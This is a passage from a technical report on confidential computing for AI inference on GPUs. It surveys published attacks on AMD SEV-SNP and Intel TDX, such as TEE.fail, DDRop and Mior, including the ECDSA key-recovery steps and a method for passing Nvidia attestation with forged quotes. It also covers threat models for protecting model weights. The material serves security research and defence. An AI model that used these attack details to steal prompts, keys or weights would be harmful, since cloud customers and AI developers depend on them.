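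Nvidia's GPUs already have several of the necessary parts, including an attestation key, a protected region and encryption hardware in the copy engines. The missing parts are mostly firmware and software. The GPU agrees on keys only with the driver in the VM, and no published feature lets a remote customer do this in the driver's place. Nvidia also doesn't describe any way for a customer to approve a list of kernels or restrict where results may go. Only Nvidia could add these features, because the GPU rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed.

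The software that serves language models would also have to change. vLLM and SGLang run largely on the CPU, where they prepare prompts and read the tokens after each step. That work would have to move to the GPU, or the prompts and answers would still appear as plaintext on the host. Weights are easier because they only need to travel in one direction. A company that cared mainly about protecting its model could benefit from direct encryption even if its prompts still went through the VM.

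### How TDISP redistributes trust

TDISP removes the session keys from the first premise and leaves the other four largely unchanged. The VM still holds plaintext, controls the GPU, decides whether to accept it, and connects it to the customer. TDISP mainly changes which parts of the host have to protect the traffic.

| Component | With bounce buffers | With TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's memory protection | Protects plaintext and session keys | Protects plaintext |
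| Nvidia's driver | Controls the GPU, encrypts data and checks tags | Controls the GPU |
| TSM | Not needed for GPU traffic, though the same component helps protect the VM | Installs the link keys, gathers the GPU's evidence and controls its access |
| IOMMU and related checks | Must keep the GPU out of all private memory | Must admit the GPU to one VM's private memory and no other's |
| The CPU's PCIe port | Handles ciphertext | Holds the link keys and handles plaintext |
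| PCIe switches | Handle ciphertext | Handle ciphertext |
| GPU | Gets only the data that the driver sends | May be able to read any private page |

Some of these changes do reduce risk. An attacker who can read the VM's memory no longer finds keys there for forging commands to the GPU. Driver developers also have fewer chances to make mistakes. Gu and colleagues warn that under the current method, developers have to work out which data needs encryption and may miss some. IDE can encrypt all traffic on the protected stream. The queue headers and completion signals that the hypervisor can currently read could also move to private memory.

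In exchange, security depends more on the host's hardware, because the data passes through the processor as plaintext. Intel requires the processor to lock the registers that route traffic, and to check that they are consistent, before it enables TDX Connect. Otherwise the hypervisor could misdirect a trusted request inside the chip, where IDE does not apply.

The TSM also has more work to do, and on Intel's processors the TDX module now does more of it. In the 2023 specification, a separate trusted VM called the provisioning agent opened SPDM sessions with devices. By March 2026, Xu's Linux patches relied on extensions to the TDX module instead. Intel's specification also allows a device to keep accessing private memory while the operator updates the module, even though the VM may be paused. During the update, the IOMMU has to enforce the limits on the GPU, and a paused VM cannot react.

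In Intel's trust model, every confidential VM on a server trusts the host platform and the TSM, so a flaw in either could affect many customers. By contrast, a VM trusts a device only after accepting it.

TDISP changes how the GPU's guarantees depend on the host processor more than it reduces that dependence. It helps most against an attacker who can read a VM's memory but cannot alter it or compromise the TSM. It does not help a remote customer who receives an attestation quote signed with a stolen key, because the server that sent it may have no working TSM, no IDE and no GPU in confidential mode.

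## Attacks that have broken host processors' protection

Researchers have read a confidential VM's private memory, altered it and forged its attestation reports, on both AMD and Intel processors. Some of these attacks need only control of the host's software, and exploit flaws that chip makers can usually fix with new firmware. Others tap or disturb the server's memory modules, and exploit the way the processor encrypts memory, which firmware cannot change.

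### Attacks on AMD's reverse map table

SEV-SNP relies on the reverse map table to keep the hypervisor out of a VM's private pages. The table is in the server's main memory, and some of its entries protect the table itself. AMD's secure processor fills in those entries when SEV-SNP starts, so an attacker who interferes during this step can leave the table unprotected from the hypervisor.

In October 2025, RMPocalypse broke the protection on AMD processors with a single 8-byte write. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) traces the flaw to a gap in synchronization between the CPU's cores and the secure processor. According to The Hacker News (2025), a hypervisor could use it to extract all of a VM's secrets and tamper with the VM's execution, with a 100 percent success rate. AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

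*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the same table through the Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's chips that carries requests between cores, memory and devices. The server's BIOS sets some of the fabric's routing, and SEV-SNP is supposed to be safe even if the BIOS is malicious. With a modified BIOS, the researchers misdirected the secure processor's writes so that it set up the table incorrectly without detecting the error. They could then read and write a VM's memory, switch on debugging for a running VM, and forge attestation reports. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025.

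In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published *Mior* (2026), a separate attack on the same routing. It sends the secure processor's reads and writes to a PCIe device that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a graphics card as the device and read and altered a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's current generation. In another test, a malicious VM presented the measurement of a harmless one. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but did not test them.

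The hypervisor can also interfere with the secure processor in other ways. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the chip, such as its power controller, to make the secure processor write values they had chosen. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a weaker flaw, in which the secure processor can read stale data from main memory and lose a VM's latest changes. That attack depends on precise timing. AMD sent fixes to server makers in November and December 2025, about six months before it published the notice.

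An operator who used RMPocalypse, Fabricked or Mior against the medical-records company could read its prompts and the GPU's session keys from the VM's memory. With Fabricked or Mior, the operator could also make a malicious VM look like the approved one that is supposed to check the GPU.

### Leaks from the processor's internal state

Skyfall, which a team at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, requires control of only the hypervisor. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, some of the VM's saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can recover it. According to The Hacker News, the team obtained a VM's register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the VM one instruction at a time until the key appeared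 there. The GPU's session keys also pass through the CPU when the driver encrypts data, so they might be exposed in the same way, but the team did not test this. *SKYFALL* also covers recovering AMD's decrypted microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor executes instructions.

The hypervisor controls interrupts, so it can pause a VM after each instruction and observe what changed. This technique, called single-stepping, makes other leaks much more precise, though it does not reveal memory contents directly. Rezabek and colleagues cite two papers that brought it to Intel's processors. TDXdown counts instructions, and TDXploit (2025) combines single-stepping with attacks on the processor's caches. Software can resist many such attacks if its timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

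Other flaws let the hypervisor disrupt a VM's execution without reading its data. StackWarp corrupts the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its local data and return from function calls. Shen and Qin say this can redirect the program or corrupt its data. AMD rates the flaw's severity at only 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scale, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* notes that fixes are available. Such scores can understate the risk to a GPU workload, because redirecting the VM's software just once could make it skip the GPU's attestation check.

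### A debugging flaw in Intel's TDX module

The worst software flaw recently found in TDX involved live migration, which moves a running VM from one server to another. A VM that allowed migration could become debuggable during the move, and the hypervisor could then compromise it completely. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) scores this flaw 7.9. It also describes four others that could leak the TDX module's confidential memory. The hypervisor, and in some cases a malicious confidential VM, could exploit them.

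Intel sent out a corrected module between September and December 2025 and planned to disclose the flaws on February 10, 2026. The flaws were found in a security review rather than through attacks on customers, but they still show the risk of adding functions to the module, which TDX Connect also does.

### How customers can detect unpatched machines

A firmware update protects a remote customer only if the customer can tell that the operator has installed it. AMD ties the key that signs attestation reports to the firmware version. As Shen and Qin explain, each chip has a secret root seed, and hashes it repeatedly to produce one seed for each version number:

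s₂₅₅ = root seed

sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ)

Firmware at version n gets a value derived from sₙ. It can hash that value again to compute the seeds for older versions, but it cannot reverse the hash to get newer ones. An attacker who takes over version 20 can therefore sign reports as version 20 or older, and a customer who requires version 21 will reject those reports.

AMD's reports list four firmware versions: the one now running, the one whose key signed the report, the one in use when the VM started, and the oldest one the operator can still roll back to. Customers should apply their minimum to the signing version, since that is the one the key proves. After an update, it may be older than the running version until the new certificates are available.

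A high version number does not always show that a fix is active, so AMD added two fields to its latest report format that list the mitigations in force when the VM started and when the chip produced the report. For the routing flaw behind Fabricked, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's list of fixes, specifies SNP firmware version 0x1D (29 in decimal) or later and mitigation bit 4 on Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", so customers should check the requirement for their exact processor instead of relying on Thomas-Krenn's list.

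The rest of the report also needs checking. The VM's policy should forbid debugging. It can also require ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the VM's memory even in encrypted form, and can forbid the hypervisor from moving the VM's pages. The platform fields show whether ciphertext hiding is active and whether the processor completed a memory test at boot. These checks do not cover software that the VM never measured. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, an attack in which the host puts malicious code into hardware description tables that the VM reads at startup. The tables are not measured, so the report looks normal.

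Intel's update process, TCB Recovery, lets customers check whether a platform has the latest fixes. Intel planned to start it for the TDX module flaws after the February disclosure, although some servers had received the new module months earlier.

EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD's processors verify microcode, let an administrator load malicious microcode and break the protection of confidential VMs. AMD says a VM can confirm the fix through its attestation report. According to the server maker MiTAC Computing, all affected platforms need new microcode, and some also need new SEV firmware before the fix can appear in that report.

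Customers may also have to wait for the server's manufacturer to supply a fix. AMD's SEV firmware fix for Mior and microcode fix for Skyfall are dated August 12, 2026. But AMD planned to send server makers the complete platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Both attacks became public in mid-November, when many operators probably could not yet install the full fix.

### The stolen root seed on Milan

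This system of version numbers fails if an attacker gets the root seed, because every version's seed is derived from it. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan processors using only software.

Shen and Qin's first attack, MilanLaunchy, ran their own code on the secure processor by installing an old firmware release with a known flaw. AMD had responded to that flaw in 2021 by raising the version number, which should have limited attackers to signing reports as the old version. But Shen and Qin found that software could still change the fuses that hold the root seed, even though AMD had blocked it from reading them. Their second attack, BadFuse, used this to recover the seed, which let them sign valid reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

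AMD replied, in a statement that Shen and Qin reproduce, that no action was necessary because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That does not help customers, because the faulty startup code is permanent, Milan processors cannot block the old firmware, and requiring a minimum version does not exclude an attacker who can sign as any version.

The damage is also limited because the attacker has to extract the seed from each chip separately, and because AMD certifies each processor family with a different key, so a key from a Milan chip cannot pass as one from a newer chip. Zen 4 and Zen 5 also check the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the first attack. A customer can therefore refuse all Milan hosts, or accept only chips whose history they trust. This matters for GPU customers because Nvidia lists Milan among the hosts for its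 Confidential Containers.

The table lists the main software attacks. None needs special equipment, apart from the PCIe device for Mior.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | VM's secrets read and its execution altered | Firmware updates |
| Fabricked (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor and BIOS | VM's memory read and altered, reports forged | Firmware updates |
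| Mior (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | VM's memory read and altered, reports forged | SEV firmware August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Registers and a disk key read | Microcode August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (SEV-SNP on Milan) | Hypervisor and the ability to replace firmware | Reports forged for any firmware version | None planned for the stolen seed |
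| Migration flaw (TDX) | Hypervisor | Migratable VM fully compromised | New TDX module, September to December 2025 |

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

Another weakness lies in the memory encryption itself. The ciphertext C that the processor writes to memory depends only on the VM's key K, the address A and the data P:

C = E(K, A, P)

This kind of encryption is deterministic, so if the VM writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. The encryption for the GPU's bounce buffers avoids this by using a new IV for each message, so two identical prompts produce different ciphertexts.

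Suppose the medical-records company's software uses one 16-byte block of memory for each patient's test result, and the block can hold only "positive" or "negative". Someone who records the ciphertext for four patients might see X, X, Y, X. The third result must then differ from the others, so anyone who learns one patient's result can work out the other three without the key.

The ciphertext depends partly on the address, so an observer can compare the contents of one location over time but cannot usefully compare two locations. This comparison works best on data with few possible values. It works poorly for copying a model's weights, which take a huge range of values and seldom change. It works well against cryptographic keys, because software often processes a key a few bits at a time.

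On AMD's older processors, the hypervisor can collect this ciphertext without extra hardware. Heracles (2025) is a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP, in which the attacker can have data of their choosing encrypted and compare the results with the VM's ciphertext. Shen and Qin group it with several other attacks on the same weakness, including CipherSteal, which steals input data from neural networks running inside a TEE. The company fears a similar theft of its prompts.

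AMD introduced ciphertext hiding to stop hypervisors from reading the ciphertext of private memory, and Intel's TDX already returns a fixed pattern when the hypervisor reads a private page. Both measures work inside the processor, so an attacker with physical access can still record the ciphertext as it travels over the wires to the memory modules.

### Tampering with memory modules

BadRAM (2024) needed no attachment to the memory bus. The researchers changed the small chip that reports each memory module's capacity so that it reported twice the real amount. Two addresses then led to the same memory cells, so the attacker could use one to bypass the processor's protection of the other. Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* reports that the attacker could replace the hash of a backdoored VM with that of a legitimate one, so the backdoored VM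 passed attestation. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the work, Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. AMD's fix is the boot-time memory test whose result appears in the attestation report.

The same team got around those fixes in 2025 with Battering RAM, which uses an interposer between the processor and a memory module. The interposer behaves normally while the server boots and passes the test, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Keysight (2025) puts the cost at under $50. The attack could read and write the memory of programs protected by the older SGX on Intel processors, and it falsified the attestation of confidential VMs on AMD processors.

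In WireTap, a passive attack also from 2025, an interposer records ciphertext and the attacker uses repetitions in it to work out a signing key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the team obtained a key for signing SGX quotes in under 45 minutes, using less than $1,000 of hardware. They demonstrated the consequences on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. One network's test system accepted a forged quote and sent them a master secret.

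Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM affects all DDR4 systems that run confidential workloads, which includes servers with Milan processors. But servers with TDX use the faster DDR5, so neither attack affected the Intel machines that host Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail (October 2025) extended the listening attack to DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and ordinary soldering irons. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, to make the data of interest pass through the one memory channel the equipment can observe.

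Chuang and colleagues targeted the Intel enclave that certifies the signing keys for SGX and TDX quotes. They recovered the enclave's key from a single signature by recording its memory traffic while it signed.

One signature is enough because of the mathematics of ECDSA, a common signature method. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a secret random number k, derives r from it, and computes s using the private key d and a public constant n:

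s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

The software derives r quickly by breaking k into groups of a few bits and looking up each group in a table. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts they recorded to the table's entries, which gave them k a few bits at a time.

The machine had Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate", so quotes forged with its key, even on a computer without a TEE, passed every normal test. The team tested this on BuilderNet, which uses TDX machines to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit from seeing other people's trades in advance.

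The team also used the weakness to extract secrets directly, without needing Intel's signing key. They recovered the private key of an SGX program belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, and used it to get the network's master key.

On AMD's Zen 5, the team extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library while it ran inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding switched on. OpenSSL's ECDSA code is designed so that its timing reveals nothing about the key, but this does not hide repeated ciphertext on the memory bus. An attacker can therefore take an application's keys from a running VM, such as the key behind a TLS certificate, although the team did not extract the AMD chip's own attestation key.

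### Passing Nvidia's attestation without protection

Chuang and colleagues then used the stolen Intel key against confidential GPU workloads. They attacked two applications deployed with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged applications in TDX VMs. One was a service for hosting Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents that run code, and the other was a web interface for a large language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection, and a user could not tell from the evidence that the protection was missing.

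The attack combined a quote forged with the stolen key and an authentic report from a confidential GPU in a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes the GPU report as borrowed from a card that the attacker runs.

| The attacker's evidence | CPU check | GPU check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed GPU report, no stolen Intel key | Fails | Passes | Customer sends nothing |
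| Quote forged with the stolen key, no GPU report | Passes | Fails | Customer sends nothing |
| Forged quote and borrowed GPU report | Passes | Passes | Customer sends secrets to an unprotected machine |

The Intel key let the attacker run the workload outside a TEE. Without the key, the attacker could not have forged a quote with the right hashes, and software that actually had those hashes would have checked the GPU properly. Because the two reports were not bound to each other, the machine receiving the secrets did not need its own confidential GPU, and one genuine card could supply attestation reports for many unprotected computers.

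Binding the two reports by requiring both to contain a hash of the same key exchange would not have protected the customer on its own. The attacker could run a modified driver on an unprotected computer, open a session with a real confidential GPU, and write that session's hash into the forged quote. The two reports would then match. The GPU would keep the host out of its protected memory, but the attacker would have the session keys and could read the prompts before they reached the GPU. Binding would still make the attack harder, because each fake machine would need its own session with a real GPU.

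The GPU itself worked correctly throughout the attack, running signed firmware, keeping its keys secret and reporting its own state accurately. SecurityWeek quotes the team as explaining that an attack on confidential VMs also breaks the GPU's attestation because Nvidia uses those VMs as its trust anchor.

### Active interference with DDR5

TEE.fail could read memory traffic but not change it. Its equipment also had to slow the memory bus, which an alert customer might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) removed both limits with an interposer whose parts cost $159. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, and someone with access to the server can install it in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software.

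DDRop drops selected writes to memory. The processor continues as if the new data had been stored, but later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The encryption keeps the contents secret but does not guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the most recent write.

On TDX, this let the team read and write other VMs' memory. They switched a victim VM into debug mode, copied its memory as plaintext, and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, and the victim's attestation looked the same afterward. They also launched their own VM and replaced its measurement with a trusted VM's, so it passed attestation as if it were running the trusted software.

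Intel offers a stronger memory setting called cryptographic integrity, which stores a short authentication code with the data. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would stop the attacker from tampering with other customers' VMs, because those use different keys, but not from forging the measurement, because the attacker's own VM produced the stale data with the right key. The default setting blocks neither attack.

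The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on AMD's processors, but its researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel's.

DDRop threatens a GPU customer more directly than TEE.fail does. With TEE.fail, an operator who has a stolen Intel key must still lure the customer to a fake machine. With DDRop, an operator whose server uses Intel's default setting can steal prompts and session keys from a genuine VM that the customer has already checked.

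| Attack | Equipment | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Memory module with altered settings | Make a backdoored SEV-SNP VM pass attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 interposer, under $50 | Read and alter SGX programs' memory, falsify SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 interposer, under $1,000 | Forge SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 interposer, under $1,000 | Forge SGX and TDX quotes, extract application keys from an SEV-SNP VM |
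| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 interposer, $159 | Read and alter TDX VMs, forge TDX measurements, interfere with SEV-SNP VMs |

### The vendors' replies

Intel said on October 28, 2025, that the results of Chuang and colleagues did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. On the same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation for the same reason. Both companies had published advisories on Battering RAM a month earlier.

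These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, since AMD's original paper on SEV-SNP excluded attacks on the memory bus. But the exclusion is partly a choice. AMD added the boot-time test against BadRAM, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack, which AMD considered out of scope but released fixes for in December 2025. Firmware could help in both cases, but it can do little about a device that records ciphertext on the bus.

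Nvidia's position is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In its white paper on Hopper and Blackwell, published two months before TEE.fail, Nvidia set a goal of protecting main memory against interposers, something only the host processor could do. But Nvidia could bind the GPU's report to the GPU's session with the VM, which would prevent attackers from using reports from unrelated machines.

### What a repair would require

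To stop attacks like TEE.fail, the processor would have to encrypt the same data differently each time it writes it. It could do this by including a version number v that increases with every write:

C = E(K, A, v, P)

Repeated data would then produce different ciphertexts, so the attacker could no longer match them to a table. The processor would also need an authentication code for each block, computed from the data, the address and v, to detect data that had been altered or moved from another address.

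There are too many version numbers to keep inside the processor, but if they are in main memory, an attacker with a device like DDRop could preserve an old version number along with the old data and its code. The usual solution is a tree of checks. Each group of version numbers gets its own version number and code, each group of those gets another, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the chip. Stale data anywhere in memory then conflicts with a value higher in the tree.

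Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to support up to a terabyte. A terabyte contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, compared with 8 million in 512 megabytes, so a tree in which each node covered eight below it would need 12 levels instead of 8. The processor can keep the upper levels in its cache, but many reads would still require extra memory accesses, and the codes and version numbers would take up space.

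Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that provides these guarantees at server scale. Intel told them that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption engine in current processors, so a fix will require new chips.

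## When the owner of the machine is the adversary

AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their threat models. How much this matters to someone relying on a confidential VM and its GPU depends on who can open the server and what restrains them.

| Who relies on the protection | Who can open the server | What restrains them | Does the exclusion of physical attacks matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hiding prompts from a cloud operator | The operator's staff | Contracts, building security and reputation | Little, unless an insider or a government is determined to get the data |
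| An AI developer protecting its weights | The host company's staff, or an anonymous owner | Contracts with a known company, almost nothing with a stranger | A lot for valuable models, and most on a stranger's machine |
| A regulator or treaty partner | The owner whose claims are in doubt | Law and inspections | It is decisive unless inspectors can detect tampering |

### A customer hiding prompts from a cloud operator

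Suppose the medical-records company rents its GPU server from a large cloud operator. The main benefit of trusted execution to the company is that the operator's administrators lose remote access to host memory. They would normally have this access, according to *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's account of its own confidential service. The benefit does not depend on resisting physical attacks.

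To use an interposer, an employee would have to bring it into the building, attach it to a server and retrieve the recorded data. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, and several people would probably know about such an attack. If one of them exposed it, the harm to the operator could far exceed the value of the data. The post concludes that relying on this security is reasonable for most purposes. But it notes that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once an attacker reaches the server, so the customer depends almost entirely on the guards.

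Legal orders weaken this argument, because a government can override the operator's contracts and forbid it to warn the customer. The post gives the example of national security letters, which are US demands for records that come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A demand for records does not obviously let the government force an operator to sabotage its own servers, but an operator under stronger legal pressure could, without opening a server, tamper with firmware or with the hardware tables that some clouds leave unmeasured.

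In remarks quoted in the post, Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, describes the main purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". An operator that cannot easily read a prompt has little to hand over. She considers it a mistake to expect the technology to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether.

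Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a customer who sends prompts to an AI company's service must trust the model's owner as well as the cloud provider if the customer cannot check the software that handles the prompts. That software could save a copy of every prompt and still produce a valid attestation report. The report's hash of the software is useful only if the customer, or an auditor the customer trusts, can inspect the software itself.

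### A developer running its weights in another company's data center

An AI developer that rents servers has similar contracts with its host, but theft of its model weights would do more lasting damage, because someone who copies them once can run the model indefinitely. The host may also have a competing AI business.

The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. Confidential computing is supposed to remove that limit by preventing the provider's administrators from accessing the weights. This works only if the provider will not or cannot attack the hardware.

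Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could deploy a model on a cloud company's servers, or even on a customer's premises, without revealing the weights. With GPUs like Nvidia's, the design also relies on a host TEE and requires the service provider to guarantee that nobody has leaked the hardware's signing key. Four months later, TEE.fail showed that someone with access to the server could extract such a key.

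The paper also applies recommendations from RAND, a research organization that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and cover attackers up to the most capable governments. For these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, and asks for a TEE with protection against physical attacks. AMD's and Intel's host TEEs do not provide that protection by themselves. A developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 would need physical security that the hosting company's employees could not bypass.

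*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, government and security, ranks confidential computing fourth among its priorities by importance. It recommends building on available hardware, and suggests projects to standardize attestation and to extend protection from running models to training them. These proposals assume that the host TEE keeps weights away from people who control the surrounding infrastructure.

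The same paper cautions that TEEs were not built to resist governments and other highly capable attackers for long. Against them, it proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and run the model, so that protecting the weights would no longer depend on the host TEE. Its memory for weights would be writable only once, and fixed circuits would keep the weights apart from inputs and outputs. The device would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions, and the host could do little more than submit a prompt and get an answer.

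A complete module is probably several years away. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years just to develop tamper resistance against governments. Even a perfect module would not stop an attacker from training an imitation of the model on its answers. Irregular, the security company that helped write this paper, used to be called Pattern Labs, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of confidential computing.

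#### Weights on a stranger's machine

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, from Manifold Labs, which rents out other people's computers, goes further than either paper. It describes running customers' models on servers whose owners are anonymous. Each owner downloads an encrypted disk image. A key service releases the decryption key only after the confidential VM sends an Intel quote with the expected measurements. The VM must then re-attest itself and its GPUs about every 72 minutes.

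This design assumes that TDX can protect a VM from someone who owns the server and can work on it undisturbed. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a fifth-generation Xeon, a processor family that Manifold Labs names as suitable. An owner with such a key could probably sign a quote with the expected measurements, receive the disk key and pass every later check. The owner could also try to tap the links between the GPUs, which are unencrypted because the system runs the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode.

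Contracts offer little help when the customer does not know who the owner is. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already screened its operators or began to do so.

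### Proving where a machine is

A standard attestation report from Intel or AMD shows that a processor is genuine but not who has custody of it. For example, Google publishes the virtual firmware for its confidential VMs, so someone could run it on a server at home and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data center. Google was reportedly working on a way to tell the two reports apart.

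The simplest remedy is an allowlist of processors in secure locations, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Each Intel quote includes an identifier for the processor, so a key stolen from an unlisted machine becomes useless. But the list is hard to compile. The Proof of Cloud registry relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls each processor, which is slow for a large fleet.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) lets the data center operator vouch for its machines. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain that each server generates an identifier when first installed. The operator signs a token stating that the identifier belongs to its inventory. The processor includes the same identifier in its quotes, and the customer checks that it matches the one in the token. A factory reset creates a new identifier, so an operator can invalidate old endorsements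 after a suspected theft. Intel has published the specification, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported in 2026 that the tools to use it had not yet shipped.

#### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to check the host's software as well as its location. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is separate from the processor and records hashes of the software a computer starts. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the TPM that identifies the server as the provider's. In the stricter of two versions, a tenant rents a whole physical server and may run a hostile hypervisor on it.

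1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip for use by the VM. The physical TPM stores the hashes.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a hash of the corresponding public key.
3. The confidential VM puts the same hash in its Intel quote.
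4. The customer checks both sets of signatures and compares the startup measurements from the quote with those from the virtual TPM.

This design is meant to stop an operator from running the VM at home while forwarding TPM requests to a server in a real data center. The hash in the VM's quote would not match the key on the distant server. If the operator modified the hypervisor, the TPM would refuse to use the key. Rezabek and colleagues proved these properties for an attacker who controls all the host's software but cannot touch the hardware, and built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. The design needs measurements of later startup stages, which AMD's SEV-SNP does not provide.

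The proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's quote. An attacker with a stolen Intel key might rent a genuine cloud server, collect evidence from its TPM and write the matching hash into a forged quote. Comparing startup measurements would not expose this, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The customer would also need to know which processor belongs with that TPM, so an allowlist or POE would be useful.

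| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Whoever compiles the list | The quote names a processor that someone has located |
| POE | The data center operator | The quote names a processor in the operator's inventory |
| DCEA | The data center operator, through the TPM's certificate | The VM and an approved hypervisor share a server that the operator has certified |

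All three schemes can exclude a stranger's server, because the stranger cannot get a trusted company to vouch for it, but none can protect a customer from the trusted company itself. An operator can attach an interposer to a certified server without moving it, and every statement about the server's location will still be true. Rezabek and colleagues openly accept this limitation, assuming that a provider would lose more in reputation and future sales than it could gain from attacking its own hardware.

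Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe another risk, in which a colluding operator removes an endorsed server from the building. The server would continue to pass until its token expired or the operator updated its inventory. These schemes also locate only the host processor, not the GPU.

A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether all this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the operators' endorsements add assurance of physical custody, but conceded that legal compulsion remains a problem. The arrangement is still useful to the medical-records company, which has to trust the operator to guard the hardware but not every administrator with remote access.

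### A regulator or treaty partner checking the owner's claims

Governments may want to verify what an AI company, or another country, does with its chips. In that case, the owner of the chips is the party that might cheat. The owner controls the building and employs the guards, and a government owner may also have a capable intelligence service. The owner's reputation offers little reassurance, since distrust of the owner is the reason for the check.

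In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. In one, a TEE attests to a workload so that a developer could prove facts about it without revealing the model, for example that the developer ran a required safety test or kept training below a legal limit. Ansari judges that this method still "requires R&D" before regulators could rely on it, and sees a substantial gap between commercial attestation and a system that could withstand a government with physical access.

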